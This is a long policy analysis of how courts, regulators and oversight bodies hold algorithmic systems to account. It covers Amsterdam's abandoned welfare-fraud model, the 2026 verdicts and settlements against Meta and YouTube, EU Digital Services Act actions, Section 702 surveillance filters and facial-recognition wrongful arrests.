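The excess of investigations probably arose because more than half of the cases in the training data needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary recipients. Under Elkan's formula for moving a probability from one population to another, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9% if half of the training cases and 7% of real ones need investigating. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The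 reversed bias is harder to explain. Three months of applications may have been too few to measure such gaps precisely, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones.

The journalists could check all this because the city cooperated. It gave Lighthouse Reports the code immediately when asked in January 2023, whereas Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The journalists therefore had to place some trust in the officials. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences didn't change the findings.

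The city then abandoned Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports dates the decision to November 2023 in its account of its methods and to autumn 2024 in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. According to Sania and colleagues, officials justified the decision with evidence that the model did worse than the existing process. They could make that comparison because they had measured the caseworkers' performance and had said in advance what the model was supposed to improve, whereas the Met has no such benchmark for its cameras.

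Amsterdam stopped the Smart Check pilot because the model failed the city's own test. The Participation Council had objected that scoring every applicant would be wrong even if the model worked, but the city had already overruled it. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably still be using Smart Check to score people who never wanted it. Instead, applications presumably went back to the caseworkers, whose work the city had found to be biased.

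## Lawsuits and regulation aimed at engagement-driven products

Amsterdam measured its welfare model's mistakes and let journalists check the figures. Social media companies also study how their products affect people, but they publish little of this research. In 2026, American lawsuits brought some of it into open court. They also tested how far a court can change a product that earns money from attention.

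### The Los Angeles verdict

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian who appears in court papers as KGM, therefore sued over the design of YouTube and Instagram instead of their content. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. Her lawyers argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters had got her addicted and contributed to her depression and distress about her looks.

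Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, argued in their defense that nobody has proved that social media causes mental illness. They also argued that the medical records of the plaintiff, Kaley, pointed to abuse at home, and that her own therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

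Kaley's lawsuit was a test case for about 2,000 others. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial. The next Los Angeles trial never reached a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection and Snap settled on 2 November, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* and *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, respectively. Settlements like these also keep evidence out of open court.

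Jurors had to decide, among other questions, whether YouTube knew, or should reasonably have known, that its design was likely to be dangerous to minors (Los Angeles County Superior Court, *Verdict Form — YouTube*, 2026). They could answer "yes" for a company that never looked into the matter as well as for one that knew and carried on, so both versions of Korinek and Balwit's Mark could lose. The punitive damages suggest that jurors thought worse of the companies than this question required, because California allows such damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. On harm, jurors had to find only that the design was a substantial factor in Kaley's troubles, and they decided nothing about other users.

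### What the internal documents prove

One Meta document shown to the Los Angeles jury contained the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to an internal memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. The two documents are strong evidence that people at Meta knew children below the age limit used the app and saw commercial value in attracting users young.

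Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. One possible answer comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which users leave only when a visit is worth less to them than doing something else, so their staying shows that the product hasn't become that bad yet.

PPC Land describes more Meta documents, which came from a separate case in New Mexico. In a May 2020 presentation, staff called approval and acceptance "huge rewards for teens" and reasoned that fewer notifications would lead to fewer sessions and therefore less time spent. Another presentation, from August 2022, reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram each week behaved in ways associated with problematic use. In a 2019 internal test, teenagers made up 26% of the people whom Meta's software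 recommended to groomers.

Documents like these can prove that employees knew of a problem and discussed what a remedy would cost, but they are much weaker evidence of how many users were harmed. Lawyers chose them because they were damaging, and an employee's slide may not reflect what the company decided. The 18.3% figure also measures behaviour, with no comparison group to show how those teenagers would have fared without Instagram.

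To measure the harm, New Mexico's expert, Zachary Ward, used a state survey to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with any concern, which implies that nearly half of all children in the age group had one. The definition of a concern was broad and included sleep deprivation as well as depression.

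Estimates of this kind are called attributable fractions. In the simplest version, if p is the share of children exposed to something and r is how many times as common a problem is among them as among other children,

attributable fraction = p × (r − 1) / (1 + p × (r − 1))

Suppose 80% of children are exposed to social media and a problem is a third more common among them than among other children. The fraction of cases attributed to exposure is then 0.267/1.267, or about 21%. But the formula measures the harm done only if exposure causes the whole difference. Unhappy children may also turn to their phones more, and then some of the 21% would have been unhappy anyway. Meta's expert criticised Ward's analysis, but the judge found the criticism incomplete and accepted the estimates. Because the estimates cover all social media, the judge reduced what Meta had to pay to reflect its market share.

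### What the New Mexico judge would not change

In March a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. In the second stage, in August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million over five years, mostly for treatment.

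He also ordered changes for users under 18 in the state. Meta must limit them to 90 hours a month across both apps, send them no notifications at night or during school hours, and hide the number of likes on posts unless a parent agrees to show it. The limit averages about three hours a day. Meta still earns money from each extra minute below that, so the limit changes its financial incentive only for the heaviest users. Among New Mexico's teenagers, the top 1% by time spent on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day.

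The judge did not restrict ranking, infinite scroll or autoplay, although he accepted that such features make the apps highly rewarding to adolescents. He considered the state's proposals for the algorithm too vague to enforce. He had already rejected Section 230 as a defence against liability, but he thought an order changing how content is displayed would probably violate both that law and the First Amendment. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, also quotes the judge's reasoning that rivals use the same features, so restricting only Meta could damage it unreasonably, and that rules for a whole industry should come from legislatures or the executive.

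A court can punish some harms that it cannot repair. Critics complained about this, but it is hard to isolate the features that do the damage. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, that the evidence against any single feature will be weaker because the features matter in combination. The New Mexico order sets no deadline for introducing the new features, and Meta said it would appeal.

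### A settlement that depends on rivals

Later in August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, just over a week into a federal trial. The judge approved the deal with the 29 states in that case the day Meta announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the settlement's main terms. Meta must limit users under 18 to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts these restrictions. Meta must also offer them a feed that isn't personalised. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

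The amount Meta pays also depends on its rivals. Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) puts the total between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, with the higher figure due only if TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube agree to similar terms. The states therefore have about $5 billion to gain from pursuing the other companies, and Meta pays the extra only once those companies can't attract its teenage users by allowing later use at night. This deals with much of the competition problem that stopped Judge Biedscheid.

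The settlement's two-hour limit changes Meta's financial incentives more than the New Mexico order does, because teens' attention stops being valuable to Meta an hour earlier each day. But the software will still encourage teens to use the full two hours. Infinite scroll stays, as a Stanford researcher points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block initially last five, according to CyberInsider.

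Meta must also show prompts that encourage teenagers to pause. These prompts are worth testing before anyone relies on them, because the Chinese bedtime reminders kept people up. Those reminders were videos that gave the recommender system more information about its users, so a plain prompt may not have the same effect.

An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data will check whether the company complies. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The public will get summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Jeff Allen, of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the full reports will apparently be confidential. If so, parents and most researchers still won't see the data.

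### What the penalties cost Meta

A company that cares only about money will change a design if

chance of losing in court × cost of losing > extra profit from the design

The left-hand side was close to zero while Section 230 kept these cases from reaching juries. The table compares several sums with Meta's profit, which Fortune (2026) puts at about $60 billion for 2025.

| Case | Sum | Time Meta took to earn it in 2025 |
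|---|---|---|
| Kaley's verdict, Meta's share | $4.2 million | 37 minutes |
| New Mexico, harm to children | $942 million | 6 days |
| Settlement with 47 states | $12.2–17.1 billion over ten years | 74–104 days |
| New Mexico, false statements about privacy | $25 billion | 152 days |

Investors seem to have made a similar calculation. Meta's shares rose 5% in after-hours trading following New Mexico's March verdict, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But New Mexico has only about 0.6% of the US population. At the same rate per resident, the $942 million would be about $150 billion nationwide, or two and a half years of Meta's profit. The settlement cost Meta about a tenth of that. Florida's attorney general refused to join it and called the payouts "peanuts", according to Orlando Weekly, so at least one state hopes to get more.

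The largest sum in the table is a penalty for misleading the public about data handling, not for addictive design. A New Mexico judge imposed it on Meta in October 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The $375 million penalty also rested partly on misleading statements, about safety. A company can reduce this kind of liability without changing its feed, by describing its product more honestly or making fewer promises. Liability for negligent design is harder to reduce this way, although a warning might have helped YouTube with the verdict form's questions about failure to warn.

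### How the EU's law works on the incentive

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not an injured person has sued. Each year they must assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors and to mental health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay an independent auditor to check their work, give approved researchers access to data, and offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

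Risk assessments, audits and data access mostly change what platforms disclose. Data that a platform has to share could still let researchers repeat something like Milli's audit without relying on a browser extension. But the company writes its own risk assessment and hires its own auditor, so it can produce extensive documentation without changing how it ranks content.

The duty to reduce risks can change which designs are profitable, because the European Commission can enforce it with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, whose 2025 revenue was $201 billion according to CJME, that is about $12 billion. Even the maximum fine might not be enough if paid only once, since a design that added 2% to revenue every year would bring in that much in three years. But the Commission can also charge a company that keeps defying it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day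 of delay, and at that rate a design that added 2% would lose money.

The clearest effect so far came in 2024, without a fine. TikTok Lite, an app TikTok had launched in France and Spain, gave users points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and by August had made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The rewards were new and easy to separate from the rest of the product, whereas infinite scroll is central to how TikTok works.

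In February 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design breaks the law, partly because infinite scroll's constant supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, the Commission came to a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram, objecting to their infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender systems. In November, it told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because the algorithm risked showing harmful content to children and vulnerable people. TikTok rejected those findings too (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

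Preliminary findings are accusations, and a company can examine the evidence, reply, and offer changes before the Commission decides whether to fine it. The findings show that a regulator is willing to challenge the features that Judge Biedscheid left to others, but they do not yet show that it can get those features changed.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for blue ticks that misled users about whose accounts had been verified, a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. All three are transparency failures, so X could fix them without changing how it ranks posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation to X's recommender system, including its switch to Grok.

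### A feed without profiling

Letting users switch off profiling affects a company's income only if many of them do it. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many people use the option. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial on X in the United States, 24% of participants were using the chronological feed before the trial began, which gives some idea of the demand. But they had volunteered for a study, and the option was a tab at the top of the screen, so the share may be different for other users and platforms.

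A company can offer a feed without profiling but make that choice hard to keep. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. The court ordered Meta to respect users' choice of feed. In Shirali's framework, Meta had made the feed harder for users to steer.

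The experiments on X suggest that even an option that stays switched on may do little for long-standing users. A teenager opening a first account has more to gain from it, but will usually start on the company's default feed.

### Laws on children's feeds and companion chatbots

Some legislatures have instead changed the default feed for children. Laws that New York and California passed in 2024 forbid platforms to give children a personalised "addictive" feed unless a parent consents. This directly changes the commercial incentive, because a company gains nothing from predicting better what a child will watch if it can't use those predictions to rank the child's feed.

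Since December 2025, Australia has banned under-16s from having accounts on major social media platforms. The government reported in January 2026 that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't show how many children still had access or whether they slept better. France approved a ban for under-15s in July 2026.

All these laws depend on knowing who is a child, and a company can't find that out without checking adults as well. An age check may require an identity document or a face scan, which creates records that somebody could steal or misuse. Privacy law can also limit age checks. Judge Biedscheid concluded that federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect data from children to check their age. Estimating age from behaviour doesn't require documents, but it does require the kind of monitoring that critics of these companies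 object to, and it will wrongly lock out some adults.

Free speech law is a bigger obstacle to regulating feeds in the United States than in Europe. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as protected expression when the platform applies its own standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do. An engagement-ranked feed comes close to this, and PPC Land reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August 2026 that algorithmic feeds served to minors aren't protected speech. Companies can reasonably reply that no feed is purely mechanical, since engineers choose the weights and demote some kinds of post. Children also have a right to receive information, and a badly drafted law could keep them from news or support groups as well as from endless videos.

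Laws on companion chatbots have so far required less. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier draft would have banned unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that clause. The final law mostly covers disclosure and emergencies, so an app that makes users feel guilty for leaving could comply by disclosing that it is software. The New Mexico order is stricter on one point, since it forbids Meta to let its chatbots have romantic or sexualised conversations with minors.

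### A duty of loyalty

A more general remedy would be to require a system to act for its user, as a lawyer must act for a client. Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey and colleagues set out this idea in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They call a system loyal to the degree that it is designed to minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain, and put the user's interests first. The ways they discuss to achieve this range from market demand, since people might prefer a loyal assistant, to strict regulation.

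The disclosure part of the proposal would probably achieve little without the rest, since warnings and labels made little difference in the shopping experiment with chatbots. A legal duty of loyalty, requiring companies to put users first, would change much more. A company under that duty couldn't defend a feed that leaves users wanting more by pointing out that they kept scrolling. A document linking fewer notifications to less time spent would become evidence of a breach if the company had kept the notifications for that reason.

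In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a similar proposal because a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company depends on advertising, that duty conflicts with loyalty to users every day, whereas a doctor's interests conflict with a patient's only occasionally. Khan and Pozen doubted that courts would enforce the new duty strictly enough to threaten the business model, and feared that a weak version would make the companies look more trustworthy than they were. A legislature could write the law so that users come first, but it would then be asking many platforms to find another way to make money.

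Courts would also have to decide what a user's interests are, and the audits show how far clicks, survey answers and general values can diverge. The duty is better suited to an assistant that books flights than to a feed, because a traveller's interest in a cheaper ticket is fairly clear. The duty would not cover people who never use the product.

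## Courts, exemptions and independent bodies overseeing state systems

A government that runs an AI system writes the rules for its own agencies, decides which facts are secret, and often exempts its security services from rules that bind everyone else. Meta, by contrast, could not change the law or classify its own documents when American states sued it. Judges, parliaments and town councils can still overrule an agency, but only if they know what it is doing, and they usually have to learn that from the agency.

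### What the exemptions leave out

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, restricts many risky uses of AI, but its national security exemption, in Article 2(3), excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whoever runs the system, including a company working for an intelligence agency. Because of the word "exclusively", police who use the same software to look for car thieves must follow the Act. But outsiders can't easily check how an agency uses a secret system.

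The EU had a legal reason to exempt national security uses from the AI Act, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. Its highest court ruled in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security, but that case concerned phone and internet data that companies had to give to British spy agencies. The ruling doesn't cancel an exemption in the AI Act itself.

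The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a country "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The treaty has no court of its own, so anyone seeking to enforce that condition would have to use another institution.

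### Europe's limits on live facial recognition

The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Each country decides whether to allow these exceptions.

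*Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of a use banned under the EU AI Act, in which police put mobile facial recognition cameras in a shopping mall to identify wanted people. London's camera vans do much the same in the street, but the Act doesn't apply in Britain.

A police force that wants to use an exception must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first if they ask for approval within 24 hours, as *Prohibited AI Practices* explains. Police may use the software only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for.

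These rules restrict live identification much more than searches of recorded video. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks whether the ban is "much ado about nothing", since the Act allows police to identify people from recordings afterwards. A protester identified the next morning may be as frightened as one identified on the spot. The Act classes searches of recordings as high-risk, so they must meet safety and oversight requirements, but the EU has postponed these.

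| Rule | Date by which it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on live facial recognition by police, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Requirements for high-risk police systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Requirements for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |
| Requirements for AI in the EU's large border and crime databases, if in use before August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

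The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Those are practical reasons, and companies also got more time. But Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that public authorities have until 2030 to bring existing systems into line. Until then, people whom police find through recorded video have to rely on data protection law and national law.

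### AI inside intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies are the hardest operators to study. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), the campaign group Privacy International pieced together how these agencies use AI, with a focus on Britain, from leaked documents, purchasing notices, policy papers and public statements. It concludes that they appear to use AI to collect and interpret huge amounts of public and private data. The tools can probably analyse people's attitudes, map their relationships, track and predict their movements, and pick out targets.

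The evidence for investment is stronger than the evidence for any particular use. The British government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs start-ups, another £330 million over four years. Amazon's cloud business has reportedly hosted data for the country's spy agencies since a 2021 contract. The former heads of the CIA and MI6 spoke publicly in 2024 about using AI to summarise material and find important details. None of this shows how many people the tools have harmed, and Privacy International's explanation is that the agencies release only hints.

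Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British agencies need approval from a minister and then a senior judge for the most intrusive warrants. The law mainly controls which data an agency may obtain, keep and examine. It sets no accuracy standard for the models analysts use to decide who in that data deserves attention. Privacy International finds that even when the government regulates AI, it exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, Privacy International (2025) also argued that Britain had missed many opportunities over nearly a decade to create a legal basis for AI tools.

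Agencies can also press for looser rules. According to Computerworld's *UK intelligence agencies seek to weaken data protection safeguards*, the agencies complained in 2023 that having a judge approve each large set of personal data was "disproportionately burdensome" when the data was public and people had little expectation of privacy. They wanted such data partly to train AI. In 2024 Parliament let a judge approve a whole category of these datasets, and an agency can then add more of the same kind itself. The agencies' complaint was reasonable for data such as a public company register, but people who post in public don't necessarily expect an intelligence agency to combine everything they have ever posted.

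### Approval by a court

A warrant requirement forces an agency to convince a judge before it acts. American judges usually ask for "probable cause", meaning good reason to believe that someone is involved in a crime or works for a foreign power. In the flagging rule, this sets a minimum probability for acting, however much the agency fears missing a threat. Warrants work best when investigators already have a suspect, but an agency that uses software to search everybody's data for suspects has no name to put on the application.

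Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies make phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. Instead, a court approves general procedures once a year. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and analysts can later search the stored messages for an American's name, under stricter rules.

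In March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approved the Section 702 surveillance programme for another year but objected to software that some agencies used to filter the data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). An earlier FBI filter let staff choose a case file from a menu and see messages from people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department decided that using it counted as a new search of the data. The FBI switched the filter off, but it hadn't kept enough records to show whether the searches had followed the rules.

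Nothing public shows that these filters used AI, but a language model that reads stored messages and picks out the interesting ones would raise the same question. If lawyers don't count this use of a model as a search, an analyst could learn what an American wrote without triggering the rules for searches.

The court noticed the problem and ordered a correction, so this kind of oversight can work. But it depends on the agency describing its software accurately, and the people whose messages analysts read can't take part. Congress now requires the court to hear from independent lawyers at each annual review, which helps a little. An agency can also buy data instead of asking for a warrant. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines American officials matching anonymous posts about a protest with datasets they bought legally. The scenario is fictional, but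 Ball argues that the technology for it already exists.

### A law that expired and a ruling that stayed secret

Congress gave the Section 702 surveillance program an expiry date so that agencies would have to justify renewing it. This led to changes in 2024. The FBI now needs approval before it searches the program's data for an American, and the Justice Department audits every such search. The number of searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). From April to November 2024, 98.5% of searches followed the rules. At that rate, about 110 of the 2025 searches would have broken the rules. But the totals may leave out searches that staff made with filters, since nobody counted those as searches at the time.

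At the next renewal, Congress couldn't agree, and the law lapsed on 12 June 2026. Surveillance continued because court orders already in force last until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The March approval lasts a year, so agencies can carry on until about March 2027. After that, they will generally need a separate court order for each target. An expiry date puts less pressure on either side when surveillance can continue after it. A month after the lapse, lawmakers seemed in no hurry, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

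The public couldn't read the March ruling. Senator Wyden (2026), a longstanding critic of the programme, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses", and that the administration had refused a request from the leaders of the Senate's intelligence committee to publish it by 15 May. The legal deadline for declassifying the ruling, 180 days, passed on 13 September. In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), citing *WIRED*, reports that the filters had let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires.

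On 24 November, the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the ruling, while members of Congress were trying to restore the law before their session ended. Lawmakers can read the classified version and so cast informed votes, but voters can't judge those votes while the ruling is secret.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Intelligence agencies reasonably say that a suspect who learns how they watch him will change his phone. Publishing a system's accuracy or blind spots could help its targets evade it. The agencies also argue that requiring a warrant for every search would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches. If the FBI kept searching for Americans at its 2025 rate, courts would have to consider about 20 applications a day. Many of those searches couldn't meet the probable cause standard because their purpose is to find out whether there is anything to suspect.

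The Oversight Board's report says that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information from Section 702. It credits the programme with helping to capture terrorists and stop cyberattacks, and says that searches for Americans helped avert threats to life. It also warns that audits can go too far, because staff who fear punishment for a mistake may avoid searches they should make. In a March statement, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, called Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" foreign intelligence tool and said he had seen no evidence of intentional abuse since the 2024 reforms (Himes (2026)).

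The 63% figure is good evidence that spying on foreigners is useful, but it has little bearing on the main dispute over whether analysts should need a warrant to read Americans' messages. Critics could accept all of those briefings and still want warrants, with an exception for emergencies. Himes also made his statement before the Justice Department had sent Congress the March ruling. He and Wyden may both be right, since a badly designed filter can cause thousands of violations that nobody intended.

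Claims that secret programmes work also need checking. Ball recalls that after Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass data collection in 2013, the agency struggled to show results beyond one intercepted $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Section 702 has a stronger record. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the agency's top lawyer, said in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* that its lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk. The Brennan Center, which wants stricter limits, replies that the transition rules are clear and that the intelligence court has already interpreted them.

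The security case is strongest for temporarily keeping live operations and technical methods secret, and much weaker for hiding a court's interpretation of the law, because a judge can explain which searches need approval without naming a target.

### Suing over a wrongful arrest

People can also hold police to account by suing them. In August 2024 someone tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that a detective ran a picture from the bank's camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. The lawsuit alleges that the detective settled on Osorio without further checks, although the department's policy treats a match only as a lead.

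Osorio went to jail, but prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's account is true, so Osorio still has to prove his.

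Some arithmetic supports the judge's reasoning. Suppose the software wrongly matches a face with one stored photo in a million, and the police search ten million photos. They will get about ten wrong matches on average. If the culprit's photo is in the collection, he is one of about 11 candidates, each with roughly a 9% chance of being the right man. If it isn't, every match is wrong. Checking where a candidate was on the day of the crime takes the police little effort and can rule him out.

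CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States in recent years. Even a few large payouts could make police more careful, especially if their employers have to pay. In Reno, Nevada, the employer's liability may depend on whether the department trained its officers properly, as Burt (2026) explains in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

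Damages do less to deter mistakes when few people sue. Osorio knew what had happened because police jailed him, but someone they stop for five minutes is unlikely to hire a lawyer.

### When a government ignores the court

National courts do little to protect dissenters when the government wants to punish them. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures online, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him for not giving advance notice of a one-person demonstration that used a "quickly assembled" object.

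In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. He couldn't prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use or tell him. The court accepted that they had, partly because nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly and the government didn't deny it. A government therefore can't necessarily defeat such a claim by keeping no records. The court also held that live facial recognition needs the strongest justification, and that using it on a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society.

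The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 for the harm, but it had no way to make Russia pay or change its practice. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022, and Russia had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments. Moscow is still expanding its network of metro cameras.

A government that wants to remain under the European Court of Human Rights responds to its rulings. After the court ruled against Britain's bulk interception of communications in 2021, Britain tightened its rules on searching the intercepted material for journalists' confidential information, but the case took most of a decade.

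### Commissioners and boards

A permanent oversight body can investigate a programme before anyone complains and read material that no plaintiff would see. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office inspects the intelligence agencies, and its judges approve their warrants. Sir Brian Leveson, the commissioner, said in 2025 that rapid advances in AI were transforming public authorities, according to Computer Weekly. AI could let an investigation cover far more people, so the office will need enough technical staff to examine the models as well as the warrants.

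The American equivalent shows how easily a government can weaken such a body. Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as an independent, bipartisan panel. Just Security reports that President Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, and too few members to start new projects. The board was reviewing the use of facial recognition at airports at the time, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025).

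A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the firings were illegal because they would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). Two months later the D.C. Circuit (2025), an appeals court, took the opposite view of the public interest, reasoning that voters lose control when courts shield officials from an elected president. That argument has some force for agencies that run programmes but is much weaker for a board whose job is to inspect the president's own agencies.

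In April 2026 the board still had only one member. That month it published a report on Section 702 that staff had written and no full board had approved. The report found that the 2024 reforms seemed to be working and cited the intelligence court's findings from 2025, although the same court had objected to the filters two weeks before the report came out. The report contains a lot of useful data, but a full board with members of both parties might have questioned the evidence more closely.

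### Votes and contracts

Town councils can control surveillance through the budget. Most of the votes to end contracts with Flock, a licence-plate camera company, came after the cameras were running. A stronger rule requires police to get the council's approval before using a new system. Alexandria, Virginia, was due to consider such a resolution for plate readers on 24 November 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). Lockport, New York, voted to remove its cameras and banned new ones.

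Councils can also vote for more surveillance. Syracuse approved seven licence plate readers days after its councillors promised to delay the decision. Such a vote doesn't mean the mechanism has failed, since residents may want the cameras and can vote councillors out if they don't. A public vote at least makes police explain what they are buying. But it can't restrain a national agency, and few councillors have the expertise to question a supplier's claims about accuracy.

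Purchasing rules can fill some of that gap. Before signing a contract, a public body can demand test results from realistic conditions, the right to let outsiders examine the software, and a clear limit on who may use the data. It can also say in advance what result would make it cancel, as Amsterdam in effect did with its welfare model. These terms are easiest to get before the contract starts, because a public body that already depends on a system has less bargaining power. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* warns that public services may otherwise come to rely on models that outsiders cannot inspect.

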